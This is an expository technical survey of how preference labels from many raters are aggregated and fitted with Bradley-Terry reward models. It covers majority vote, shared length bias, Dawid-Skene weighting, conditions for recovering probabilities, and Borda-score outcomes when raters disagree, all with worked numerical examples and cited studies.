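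Their results also support the warning about over-reading. The three strong models' majority was right on 93.3% of those pairs. A mixed panel of eleven strong and weak judges had 3.8 effective votes and scored slightly lower, at 91.5%. On 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about safe responses, the mixed panel scored higher, with 71.3% against 68.0%. In another test, Hossain and colleagues changed the reference answers on up to 20% of 2,000 pairs, choosing pairs so that the majority was wrong on almost all the changed ones. This made the majority less reliable, but the measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective number of votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0, which would suggest a more independent panel.

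### A bias that everyone shares

The share of pairs on which most raters favor the wrong option limits how accurate a large panel can be. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, prove a version of this for juries. Their jurors all see the same evidence, which may be misleading, as when the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the crime scene. If each juror is more likely than not to read the evidence as an ideal observer would, the majority verdict converges on that observer's verdict as the jury grows. The jury's chance of being correct therefore approaches, but can't exceed, the chance that the evidence isn't misleading.

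Raters all read the same two responses, so the same text can mislead many of them at once. Suppose each rater is right 70% of the time on nine pairs out of ten, but only 30% of the time on the tenth, where something in the text is misleading. The average label is then right 66% of the time. If errors were independent across the whole dataset, a majority vote of 25 such raters would be right on 95% of pairs. Because the errors cluster on the misleading pairs, it would be right on only 89%, and adding more raters could never raise that above 90%.

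A preference for longer responses is enough to mislead raters in this way. Suppose the shorter response $a$ is better than $b$ by 0.4 on the Bradley-Terry scale, but the extra length of $b$ adds 0.8 to its appeal for every rater. The chance of a vote for $a$ is then $1/(1+e^{0.4}) \approx 0.40$. The better response wins a majority 32% of the time with five votes, 15% with 25, and only 2% with 101. Even though the votes are independent, collecting more of them makes the wrong answer look more certain. The majority tends to favor the worse response only when the bias is larger than the quality gap, so close pairs, where a developer has most reason to collect extra votes, are most at risk.

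There is a fair amount of evidence that raters favour longer responses. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects findings from several methods of gathering preferences that show this, and others that show raters favour responses that match the user's beliefs. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the winning answers to clinical cases were systematically longer, and that preference was associated with worse scores on the criteria most relevant to patient safety. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports only a modest, though consistent, length difference between chosen and rejected responses.

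Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *JudgmentBench*. They had 51 lawyers compare legal documents that an AI model wrote at three levels of quality, set by its prompt. The lawyers chose the higher-level document 66.9% of the time. But the higher-level documents were also longer, so the researchers regenerated weaker documents to make them the longer ones and collected 300 new comparisons. They estimate that about 66% of the original advantage over chance is associated with length. For this estimate, they assume that being longer helps the best documents as much as being shorter hurts them.

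Yang and colleagues avoid calling all of this bias, because good legal work often covers edge cases, which takes space. Their caution seems right. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes two attempts to remove the influence of length from reward models. Both lowered overall accuracy at predicting preferences and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people do want the longer answer. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of examples with trusted answers to find shared mistakes. Developers can use such a set to tell a bias toward length from a good reason to prefer it, provided someone can determine the trusted answers.

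### Weighting raters by their reliability

If some raters are better than others, it makes sense to count their votes for more. Suppose that rater $j$ is right with probability $q_j$, that errors are independent, and that before any votes either response is equally likely to be the better one. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that $a$ is better are

$$\sum_j s_j \ln\frac{q_j}{1-q_j},$$

where $s_j$ is $+1$ for a vote for $a$ and $-1$ for a vote for $b$. A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. Two of the weaker raters can no longer outvote the stronger one, which repairs the earlier example.

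The difficulty is that nobody knows the $q_j$. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate them without knowing the right answers. They had patient records in mind, where observers make errors and the true entry may never come to light. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Guess the correct answer to each item, usually by majority vote.
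2. Treat those guesses as true and work out how often each rater departs from them.
3. Recompute the probable answer to each item, giving each rater the weight that their error rate implies.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the estimates stop changing.

In the full version, each rater has a table of error rates with a row for each possible true answer, so the table can capture a rater who is good at spotting one kind of item and poor at another. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, note that the procedure often estimates an error rate of exactly zero. A rater with that estimate gets infinite weight, and no number of less-than-perfect raters can overrule them. Pullin and colleagues prefer a version that starts from mild prior beliefs about accuracy, which keeps the estimates away from the extremes. Bucarelli, Purificato and colleagues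 note in *When Annotators Disagree* that the procedure's starting guesses also matter.

Reweighting judges doesn't correct the mistakes they share. When Kohli applied Dawid-Skene to the nine AI judges, accuracy fell from 72.0% to 70.7% on MNLI, rose by 0.8 points on AlphaNLI, and stayed the same on RewardBench. If most of the panel is wrong about an item, Dawid-Skene first treats the wrong answer as true, then gives a lower score to the judges who got it right.

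*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) assumes that each rater behaves in a constant way, that a rater's response depends on an item only through its true label, and that errors are independent once that label is fixed. This model does not allow for raters with a minority taste, who consistently want something else.

Suppose nine raters label the same large set of response pairs. Six prefer concise answers and three prefer detailed ones. On 60% of the pairs, one response is plainly better and both groups prefer it. On the other 40%, the two groups prefer different responses. Each rater mistakenly chooses the response they don't prefer on 10% of the pairs.

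The first majority vote agrees with the concise camp on about 91% of the contested pairs. The concise raters look 89% accurate against those results, and the detailed raters 61%. The detailed raters' votes now count for less, so the next set of labels follows the concise camp more closely, which makes the detailed raters look worse again. The accuracy estimates settle near 90% and 58%. At those values, a concise rater's vote has a weight of 2.20 and a detailed rater's 0.32, so one concise rater outweighs six detailed ones. If three detailed raters and one concise rater label a new contested pair and each votes with their camp, a plain majority picks the detailed response, but Dawid-Skene picks the concise one and gives it a 77% chance of being truly better.

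The three detailed raters are as careful as the other six. They agree with one another on 82% of pairs, as often as the concise raters do, whereas three careless raters with 58% accuracy would agree with one another only about half the time. The method gives detailed and careless raters the same low weight because it scores each person against the estimated truth and treats any further pattern in their errors as coincidence. If the two groups disagreed on more than half the pairs, the detailed raters' estimated accuracy would drop below 50% and their weight would turn negative, so their vote for a response would count as evidence against it.

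Pullin and colleagues say the aim is to estimate each item's true class "to the extent that this is meaningful and well-defined". That condition matters little for an X-ray, but it may rule the method out for a choice between a concise and a detailed answer. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) raises a similar concern about a model that learns each annotator's judgements separately. If developers weight the annotators to predict the majority label better, under-represented views may fare worse than under plain majority vote.

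Outvoted annotators may not be a random subset. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) examined a dataset in which annotators judged the sentiment of texts and described their own backgrounds. Average agreement with the combined labels was 0.42 for White annotators and 0.37 for Black annotators, a small but statistically significant difference. Differences by gender and politics were not significant. Weighting those annotators by their agreement with the combined labels would, on average, give Black annotators somewhat less influence in the next round.

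## When does fitting a Bradley-Terry model recover the target?

Majority vote handles each pair separately, so it needs several labels per pair, and many preference datasets have only one. A Bradley-Terry fit can work with one because it estimates a reward for each response, so a label on one pair helps estimate the preference probabilities on others. The model assumes that the log-odds of preferring one response to another equal the difference between their rewards. If this holds, enough labels recover the probabilities and the reward gaps as well as the winners. Otherwise, the fitted probabilities will be wrong for some pairs, and more data will not correct them.

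### The likelihood and its maximum

For responses $i$ and $j$ to the same prompt, we can write the model's preference probability as

$$p_{ij} = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Let $w_{ij}$ be the number of labels that favour $i$ over $j$, and $m_{ij} = w_{ij}+w_{ji}$ the number of labels on the pair. If the labels are independent, the logarithm of their joint probability is

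$$\ell(r) = \sum_{i\neq j} w_{ij}\,\log \sigma(r_i - r_j),$$

and fitting the model means choosing the rewards that make $\ell$ as large as possible. Raising $r_i$ slightly changes $\ell$ at the rate

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial r_i} = \sum_j \big(w_{ij} - m_{ij}\,p_{ij}\big).$$

At the maximum, the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to each response's score is zero, so each response's expected wins equal its observed wins. If a response won 30 of its 40 comparisons, its fitted probabilities of winning those comparisons add up to 30.

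The condition involves only each response's total number of wins. Suppose three of the labels put $A$ over $B$, $B$ over $C$ and $C$ over $A$. Reversing all three leaves these totals unchanged, so the fitted rewards stay the same. Hamilton and colleagues show that if win totals carry all the labels' information about the rewards, the probabilities must have the Bradley-Terry form.

A reward model computes its scores from a network's parameters instead of fitting a separate score for each response. In the simplest case, the score is a weighted sum of text features, so the fit matches feature totals rather than wins. If length is one of the features, the model's predictions reproduce the average length difference between chosen and rejected responses in the training data, whatever caused that difference.

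The labels fix the rewards only up to an added constant, and when raters only compare responses to the same prompt, that constant can differ between prompts. A score of 3 on one prompt and 2 on another is then no evidence that the first prompt got the better answer. Statisticians usually fix the constant by setting the reward of one reference response to zero or by making all the rewards sum to zero. Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022), in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, show that the sum-to-zero rule gives the smallest total variance, while a poorly chosen reference response makes all the other rewards look more uncertain. The constants don't matter in the reinforcement learning step, because they cancel when the probabilities for each prompt are rescaled.

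### One label per pair

If raters label every pair of 101 equally good responses once, they produce 5,050 labels. One label gives almost no information about its own pair, but each response appears in 100 comparisons, and there are only 100 independent reward gaps to estimate. The standard error of a fitted gap is about 0.28, or 7 percentage points of preference probability. Voting on a single pair would take about 50 labels to reach that precision. *Moment estimation in paired comparison models with a growing number of subjects* (2025) credits Simons and Yao with the general result, proved in 1999, that the estimates converge as the number of items grows while the number of comparisons per pair stays fixed.

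Chatbot leaderboards resemble this example. Sun and colleagues cite an arena dataset with 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, which is over 26,000 per model. In reward-model data, by contrast, each response typically appears in only one comparison, so $N$ responses come with $N/2$ labels, while estimating $N$ separate scores takes at least on the order of $N\log N$. A response that wins its only comparison is undefeated, so fitting separate scores would make its reward infinite.

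The pooling therefore has to come from the text. A reward model works from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the prompt and response, and tends to give similar scores to similar embeddings. A label on one pair then affects the scores of similar responses to other prompts. Sun and colleagues prove that a well-trained network of suitable size recovers the preference probabilities as the number of labels $n$ grows, if the true reward is a smooth enough function of the embedding. Apart from logarithmic factors, their error bound shrinks like $n^{-s/(s+d)}$, where $d$ is the length of the embedding and $s$ reflects how smooth and regular the true probabilities are.

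With $s=4$ and $d=4{,}000$, a million times as much data would shrink that bound by only slightly more than 1%. Reward models evidently learn faster than this, perhaps because preferences depend on far fewer than 4,000 directions in the embedding. The theorem shows that pooling through text can work, but not why a practical number of labels is enough.

### Three responses

In the Bradley-Terry model the odds $p_{ij}/p_{ji}$ equal $e^{r_i-r_j}$, so odds multiply along a chain:

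$$\frac{p_{AC}}{p_{CA}} = \frac{p_{AB}}{p_{BA}} \times \frac{p_{BC}}{p_{CB}}.$$

Suppose raters prefer $A$ to $B$ 75% of the time and $B$ to $C$ 75% of the time. Those are odds of 3 to 1 each, so the model requires odds of 9 to 1 for $A$ over $C$, or 90%.

Hamilton and colleagues recount Thomas Jech's argument for this rule, which judges $A$ against $C$ using only their comparisons with $B$. $A$ wins if $A$ beats $B$ and $B$ beats $C$, $C$ wins if both results go the other way, and any other outcome is left undecided. Here $A$ wins with probability $0.75^2 = 0.5625$ and $C$ with probability $0.25^2 = 0.0625$, so the odds are again 9 to 1. This is a sensible way to guess the result of an unseen comparison, but raters who see $A$ and $C$ side by side need not favor $A$ at those odds.

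Suppose those raters prefer $A$ to $C$ only 60% of the time. This could happen even if no rater made a mistake. For example, 50% of the pool could rank the responses $ABC$ from best to worst, 20% $CAB$, 20% $BCA$, 5% $ACB$ and 5% $BAC$.

If raters compare the three pairs equally often, the best fit follows from the condition on wins. By symmetry $B$ sits halfway between the others, so we can write the rewards as $a$, $0$ and $-a$. Response $A$'s two win rates add up to $0.75+0.60$, which gives

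$$\sigma(a) + \sigma(2a) = 1.35, \qquad a \approx 0.494.$$

The fitted probabilities are about 62%, 62% and 73%. Each is wrong by 13 points. The errors are equal in size because they must cancel when each response's win probabilities are added up. With more labels, the estimates converge to these wrong values.

The values also depend on how often raters see each pair:

| Comparisons of $A$ with $C$ | $A$ over $B$ | $B$ over $C$ | $A$ over $C$ |
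| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One for every ten on each other pair | 72% | 72% | 87% |
| As many as on each other pair | 62% | 62% | 73% |
| Ten for every one on each other pair | 56% | 56% | 62% |
| True probabilities | 75% | 75% | 60% |

Each rater's preferences are the same across the first three rows. If a developer rarely pairs $A$ with $C$, the fitted model assigns 87% probability to one of them being preferred, although raters split 60–40 between them.

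Psychologists and economists classify such patterns by how closely the probabilities follow an ordering. Under weak stochastic transitivity, if most raters prefer $A$ to $B$ and most prefer $B$ to $C$, then most prefer $A$ to $C$. Strong stochastic transitivity also requires the majority for $A$ over $C$ to be at least as large as each of the other two. The 75–75–60 example satisfies the weak condition but not the strong one.

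Any model in which the preference probability rises with the reward gap satisfies the strong condition, because the gap from $A$ to $C$ is the sum of the other two gaps. Replacing the logistic curve with another increasing curve therefore won't fix the fit. Thurstone's normal curve would require raters to prefer $A$ to $C$ 91% of the time, compared with 90% for Bradley-Terry.

### The conditions for recovery

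For the fit to recover the true probabilities and reward gaps, it is enough that:

- The preference probabilities factor into scores, so that odds multiply as above.
- The comparisons connect all the responses, with wins in both directions across every split.
- The labels are independent.
- The reward class, meaning the set of reward functions that the model can represent, contains the true one.
- There are enough labels for the size of the margins.

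Wu and colleagues give a short proof for a fixed set of responses with a separate score for each. As raters are added, the share of wins on each pair approaches its true probability $p$. If the model predicts $q$ for that pair, the pair contributes an amount proportional to

$$p\log q + (1-p)\log(1-q)$$

to the log-likelihood, and this is largest when $q = p$. The true rewards give $q = p$ on every pair at once, so no other rewards can do better. If the maximum is also unique, the fit must converge on the true rewards.

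L. R. Ford showed in 1957 that a dataset has a unique, finite maximum likelihood estimate when, for every way of dividing the responses into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. Bong and Rinaldo (2021), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, describe two ways this condition can fail. If raters never compare responses across the two groups, more comparisons within each group cannot determine how the groups' scores relate. If one group wins every comparison with the other, the likelihood keeps rising as the gap between their scores grows, so no finite gap maximizes it. Butler and Whelan, in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, note that fitted probabilities can then be exactly 0 or 1.

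This happens easily with few labels. A response that raters prefer to each alternative 90% of the time has a 35% chance of winning all of its first ten comparisons. Capping the size of the rewards guarantees finite estimates, but Bong and Rinaldo point out that developers rarely know what cap to choose.

A wide margin makes the winner easy to identify but the reward gap harder to measure. A label's information about the gap is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for an even pair, 0.09 at 90% and about 0.01 at 99%. Telling a 99% preference from a 99.9% one takes many labels, since nearly all of them will favour the same response in both cases.

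Independence can fail mildly without changing what the estimates converge to. The proof by Wu and colleagues averages over raters, so correlations among one rater's labels only make the estimates less precise than they would be with the same number of independent labels. Mistakes shared across the whole pool of raters, however, don't average out.

A bias that every rater shares does not violate any of these conditions. In the earlier example where length added 0.8 to a response's appeal, the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly, and a perfect fit would include the 0.8 in the reward.

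### How fast the error shrinks

Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, give an error bound for finite datasets. Take $n$ responses, each with its own score, and suppose that every pair has at least probability $p_{\min}$ of being chosen for comparison. If the model is correct and the rewards stay within a fixed range, then with probability approaching 1 the largest error in any fitted reward gap is at most a constant times

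$$\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{n\,p_{\min}}} + \frac{(\log n)^2}{n\,p_{\min}}.$$

The quantity $n\,p_{\min}$ is roughly the smallest expected number of other responses that any response is compared with. Quadrupling it halves the first term and quarters the second. The theorem requires $n\,p_{\min}$ to grow faster than $(\log n)^2$ for the error to vanish as the dataset grows. Some growth is necessary, because fewer than $\log n$ random comparisons per response would probably leave some responses unconnected.

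The error bound also grows with the range of the rewards. If the best response scores $\kappa$ above the worst, the more detailed version of the bound multiplies the first term by $e^{\kappa}$ and the second by $e^{2\kappa}$. Widening the range from 2 to 4 therefore makes the first term about 7 times larger and the second about 55 times larger. These are upper limits with unspecified constants, so they show what affects the error, but a developer can't use them to calculate how many labels to buy.

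The error also depends on which pairs are compared. Han and colleagues liken each compared pair to a wire that conducts better the more labels it has. The error in the estimated gap between two responses then depends on the electrical resistance between them. Suppose $A$–$B$ and $B$–$C$ have 100 labels each, at the 75% probabilities from before. Each estimated gap has a variance of $1/(100\times0.75\times0.25) = 0.053$. These variances add, like resistances in series, so the estimated gap between $A$ and $C$ has a standard error of 0.33. If the true probability for $A$ over $C$ is 90%, another 100 labels directly on that pair add a parallel wire and reduce the standard error to 0.23.

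A second part of their bound depends on the whole network. It grows when the responses fall into clusters with few comparisons between them, even if each cluster contains many labels.

### What the training data determine

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, don't assume that rewards exist. They start from the data, which they treat as a random sample of triplets, each with a prompt, a winner and a loser. For a given prompt, let $T_{ij}$ be the probability that a triplet has response $i$ as the winner and response $j$ as the loser. The preference probability for $i$ over $j$ is then

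$$p = \frac{T_{ij}}{T_{ij}+T_{ji}}.$$

They prove that a Bradley-Terry model can reproduce these probabilities if and only if we can give each response a positive number $h_i$ so that

$$\frac{T_{ij}}{T_{ji}} = \frac{h_i}{h_j}$$

for every pair that occurs in the data. The reward of response $i$ is then $\log h_i$. In the 75–75–60 example, the first two pairs require $h_A/h_C$ to be 9 and the third requires it to be 1.5, so no such numbers exist.

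One way of producing data guarantees the condition. Suppose that for each prompt the winner comes from a distribution $p_+$ and the loser comes independently from a distribution $p_-$. The ratio becomes

$$\frac{T_{ij}}{T_{ji}} = \frac{p_+(i)\,p_-(j)}{p_+(j)\,p_-(i)},$$

which has the required form with $h_i = p_+(i)/p_-(i)$. For instance, let winners be $A$, $B$ and $C$ with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and losers with probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Among triplets containing $A$ and $C$, response $A$ is the winner with odds of $0.36$ to $0.04$, or 90%. The other two pairs come out at 75%, as the model requires.

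Developers can construct data that satisfy the Bradley-Terry model, without any rater judgments, by taking every winner from a good generator and every loser from a bad one. The fitted reward, $\log(p_+/p_-)$, measures how much more likely the good generator is than the bad one to produce a given text. Whether this reward matches anyone's preference depends on the choice of generators.

The converse holds only in a weaker form. Pukdee and colleagues show that if the preference probabilities fit Bradley-Terry, some dataset with independent winners and losers has the same probabilities, but winners and losers in the actual dataset may still be dependent. In the example just given, independence would require $A$ to face itself in 12% of triplets. Raters who only ever see two different responses produce dependent winners and losers, but their preferences can still follow Bradley-Terry exactly.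 Pukdee and colleagues suggest treating strong dependence, such as when winners are made by editing the losers, as a warning that the model may not fit.

Their next theorem explains what training does when the model doesn't fit. It uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between a true probability $p$ and a prediction $q$:

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

This is zero when $q = p$ and positive otherwise. To get the theorem, collect the triplets that contain the same two responses. Their average training loss is $-p\log q - (1-p)\log(1-q)$, which equals $D(p\,\|\,q)$ plus a term that doesn't depend on the rewards. Averaging over pairs gives

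$$\text{loss} = \text{constant} + Z\;\mathbb{E}\big[D(p\,\|\,q)\big],$$

where $Z$ is a positive constant and the average weights each pair by how often it occurs in the data. Training therefore projects the true probabilities onto the Bradley-Terry family: among all the probabilities the model can produce, it looks for the ones with the smallest average divergence. The weights are why the three-response fit changed with the number of $A$–$C$ comparisons.

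Pukdee and colleagues checked this on synthetic data by building two sets of preference probabilities with the same projection, one that fits Bradley-Terry and one that doesn't. As the training set grew from 128 to 131,072 triplets, the learned rewards approached the same target in both cases, with the typical error falling from about 0.25 to 0.10 or below. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 points for the data that fit Bradley-Terry, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 points for the data that didn't. A developer who checked only whether the rewards had stabilised would see no difference between the two runs.

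### Margin and connectivity

Pukdee and colleagues also ask how many pairs a reward model will put in the right order. They use "margin" for the reward gap between two responses, so a large margin in their sense also means a preference probability far from one half. A model can only misorder a pair if its error in the gap is at least as large as the gap. For any threshold $k$, then, a misordered pair must have either a true gap below $k$ or an error of at least $k$. Bounding the second group gives

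$$\text{accuracy} \;\ge\; \Pr(\text{gap} \ge k) \;-\; \frac{D\,C}{k^2\,\lambda},$$

where $D$ is a constant and $C$ shrinks with more data and grows with the flexibility of the reward class. The last quantity, $\lambda$, measures connectivity. To compute it, take two candidate reward functions and divide how much they differ on the training pairs by how much they differ on the test responses. The smallest such ratio is $\lambda$. If two candidates agree on every training pair but disagree on the test responses, $\lambda$ is zero and the labels can't decide between them. With a separate score for each response, $\lambda$ reduces to a standard measure of how well connected the comparison network is.

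In simulations with 16 items, spacing the true scores evenly made the order easier to learn from small samples, mostly because it widened the narrowest gaps. Choosing losers that were all very bad or all nearly as good as the winners lowered both connectivity and accuracy. High connectivity didn't guarantee high accuracy, which is expected because connectivity is a worst-case measure.

They then trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four real datasets and tested them all on one of the four, UltraFeedback, which contains general instruction-following comparisons. SHP contains preferences from Reddit, and the other two focus more on safety.

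| Training data | Average reward gap | Connectivity ($\times 10^{-4}$) | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP has the smallest gaps but beats both safety datasets, which fits the idea that connectivity matters. The evidence is thin, though, because there are only four datasets and the top one had the advantage of containing the same kind of data as the test set. PKU-SafeRLHF also slightly outperformed HH-RLHF despite having about a quarter of its connectivity. Another reward model supplied the test labels, so the accuracies measure agreement with that model rather than with people.

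### Getting the order right

Accuracy of this kind measures only whether the better response scores higher. Calibration is more demanding, since it requires raters to choose a response about 73% of the time when the model predicts 73%. In the 75–75–60 example, the fitted model ranks $A$, $B$, $C$ in the right order but gets every probability wrong.

A fit can recover the order of responses under weaker conditions than it needs to recover the probabilities. If raters compare all pairs equally often, the fitted rewards rank responses by their average win rate. Strong stochastic transitivity guarantees that this ranking agrees with the majority on every pair. If most raters prefer $A$ to $B$, then $A$ does at least as well as $B$ against every other response, so its average can't be lower. Weak stochastic transitivity doesn't guarantee this agreement. Suppose 51% prefer $A$ to $B$, 51% prefer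 $A$ to $C$ and 99% prefer $B$ to $C$. Response $A$ wins both of its comparisons, but $B$ has the higher average win rate and gets the higher reward.

Missing comparisons also remove the guarantee. Suppose most raters rank four responses $A$, $B$, $C$, $D$ from best to worst, but the data contain only three pairs: 60% prefer $A$ to $C$, 51% prefer $C$ to $D$, and 90% prefer $B$ to $D$. These percentages are consistent with strong stochastic transitivity, but the fit scores $A$ only 0.45 above $D$ and $B$ 2.20 above $D$, so it ranks $B$ above $A$. Crippa and Fedchenko (2024) prove that a connected set of comparisons determines the whole ranking under Bradley-Terry, but only part of it under strong stochastic transitivity alone. A reward model's confidence in its ranking of responses that nobody compared therefore comes from the Bradley-Terry formula as well as from the labels.

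Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to rank responses in the right order, because any increasing transformation of the true reward leaves the best response unchanged. They propose training an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response won its comparison, which aims to recover that order without relying on the Bradley-Terry formula. Their argument holds when a developer generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

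It doesn't hold for reinforcement learning with a penalty for drift, where the ideal solution multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{\beta r}$. In the three-response example with equal comparisons, the fitted gap between $A$ and $C$ is 0.99, while a 60% preference corresponds to a gap of 0.41. With $\beta = 5$, training on the fitted rewards multiplies the probability of $A$ relative to $C$ by about 140, whereas a gap of 0.41 would multiply it by about 8.

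## What does the fitted model return when raters want different things?

A reward model gives each response a single score, so when raters want different things, fitting the model settles their disagreement. The fit finds the Bradley-Terry probabilities closest to the true ones. When the responses all answer a single prompt and each has its own free score, the fitted rewards rank them by Borda score. A response's Borda score is the average probability that it beats a randomly drawn competitor. It is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed an equivalent voting rule in the eighteenth century.

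### Why the fit ranks by Borda score

Suppose a prompt has $m$ responses, raters compare every pair equally often, and there are so many labels that the share of votes on each pair equals its preference probability $p_{ij}$. At the maximum of the likelihood, each response's expected wins equal its observed wins:

$$\sum_{j\neq i} \sigma(r_i - r_j) = \sum_{j\neq i} p_{ij}.$$

Add one half to both sides, as if each response also tied with itself, and divide by $m$. The right-hand side is now the Borda score $B_i$. The left-hand side is $f(r_i)$, where

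$$f(t) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \sigma(t - r_j).$$

So $B_i = f(r_i)$ for every response, with the same function $f$. Every term of $f(t)$ increases with $t$, so $f$ does too, and a response with a higher Borda score therefore has a higher fitted reward. The proof doesn't assume that the $p_{ij}$ follow the Bradley-Terry model, so it holds however much the raters differ.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation back to Zermelo. Bradley, Terry and Ford each rederived it, but all of them assumed that the Bradley-Terry model was true. Anderson and co-authors stated the general result in 2009. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) applied it to reward learning, and credits Rajkumar and Agarwal with similar earlier work. The paper uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, including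 who the rater is, which instructions they followed, and even passing errors of judgement.

### A majority favourite in second place

Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses $A$, $B$, $C$ from best to worst, the other 40% rank them $B$, $C$, $A$, and nobody makes mistakes. Response $A$ beats both $B$ and $C$ by 60 to 40, so it is the Condorcet winner, a response that a majority prefers to each of the others.

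The average win rates against the other two responses are 60% for $A$, 70% for $B$ and 20% for $C$. The fitted model therefore ranks $B$ first, with rewards of 1.55 for $B$, 1.24 for $A$ and 0 for $C$.

| Pair | True probability | Fitted probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $A$ over $B$ | 60% | 42% |
| $A$ over $C$ | 60% | 78% |
| $B$ over $C$ | 100% | 82% |

Reinforcement learning then acts on the gap of 0.31 between $B$ and $A$. With $\beta = 5$, it makes $B$ about 4.6 times more likely relative to $A$ than it was in the starting model, although most raters would rather have $A$. (Replacing the labels on each pair with a majority vote before fitting would put $A$ first.)

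There is a good case for $B$. Nobody ranks it last, whereas 40% of raters rank $A$ last. If a first place is worth two points and a second place one, $B$ averages 1.4 points and $A$ averages 1.2. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda's rule as favouring broad acceptability over narrow majorities. They also report the standard complaint that the rule can favour bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

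The case for $A$ is that $C$ shouldn't matter, because every rater thinks $C$ is worse than $B$, and $A$ would win without it. A defender of $B$ can reply that $C$ carries some information, because $B$'s supporters rank it between $B$ and $A$, while $A$'s supporters rank nothing between the two. That might mean $B$'s supporters feel more strongly, or only that somebody happened to include a response like $C$.

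Which response ranks first depends on how often $C$ appears. If the developer draws both responses in a pair independently from some pool, the theorem still holds, with competitors weighted by their share of the pool. In this example, $B$ ranks first only if $C$ makes up more than 20% of the pool. With one copy of each response, $C$ makes up a third. Adding three near-identical paraphrases of $A$ lowers $C$'s share to a sixth, so $A$ and its copies rank first even though no rater's preferences have changed.

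This could easily happen with text from a language model, which tends to produce the same answer in many slightly different wordings. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours. The correction keeps the fitted rewards stable when someone adds a near-copy, but the developer has to decide how to measure closeness.

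Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda's rule also gives raters a reason to answer tactically. In the example, if slightly more than a third of $A$'s supporters falsely claimed to prefer $C$ to $B$, $B$'s average win rate would fall below 60% and $A$ would win. A paid rater who sees a few random pairs would struggle to do this, but an organised group of users might manage it.

### Win rates and average benefit

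Borda scores count how many raters prefer a response, and they take little account of how much. Suppose 60% of raters prefer $A$ to $B$ by 2 reward units and 40% prefer $B$ to $A$ by 4, and each rater follows the Bradley-Terry model with their own rewards. The share of labels for $A$ is

$$0.6\,\sigma(2) + 0.4\,\sigma(-4) = 0.6\times0.881 + 0.4\times0.018 \approx 0.54.$$

The average reward gap is $0.6\times2 - 0.4\times4 = -0.4$, in favour of $B$, but the fit gives $A$ the higher reward, and more labels only make that result more certain. The reversal happens because the logistic curve flattens as the gap grows. A rater with a gap of 2 picks their favourite 88% of the time, and doubling the gap raises this only to 98%.

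Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Their labels train the chatbot to mention it less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but the students who need the grant lose a great deal.

Average reward has its own problems as a target. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. "4 units" is also hard to interpret, because we can't use labels to separate how much a rater cares from how carefully they judge. So adding up rewards across people assumes that everyone's choices are equally noisy.

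The fitted model sometimes ranks responses by average reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this happens if raters' deviations from the average are independent across responses and have the same distribution for each, except for some unusual distributions. These conditions fit a case where every response appeals a little more to some people than to others, but not the Pell Grant example, where opinions vary far more about one response than about the rest. They also prove that when part of the context is hidden, no method can always recover the order of average rewards from comparisons alone.

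One test of the effect of hidden context used HH-RLHF, a dataset in which raters judged half the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The reward model's input doesn't include which instruction the rater followed. The test used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and measured how often each reward model scored the harmful response above a safe one.

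| Training labels | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained on both sets of labels is nearly as accurate on helpfulness as the specialist, but it scores the harmful response higher a quarter of the time. Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained a model that gives each response a range of possible scores. Ranking responses by the low end of that range lowered the rate to 13.4%, with 66.2% accuracy on helpfulness. So the labels contained information about the conflict that was lost when each response got a single score.

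### How much average utility can be lost?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the worst possible loss. In their model, each user assigns every response a utility between 0 and 1, and prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability $\sigma(\eta(u(x)-u(y)))$. A higher $\eta$ makes choices follow utilities more closely. With $\eta = 5$, a user picks the better response 62% of the time when the utilities differ by 0.1, and 99% of the time when they differ by 1.

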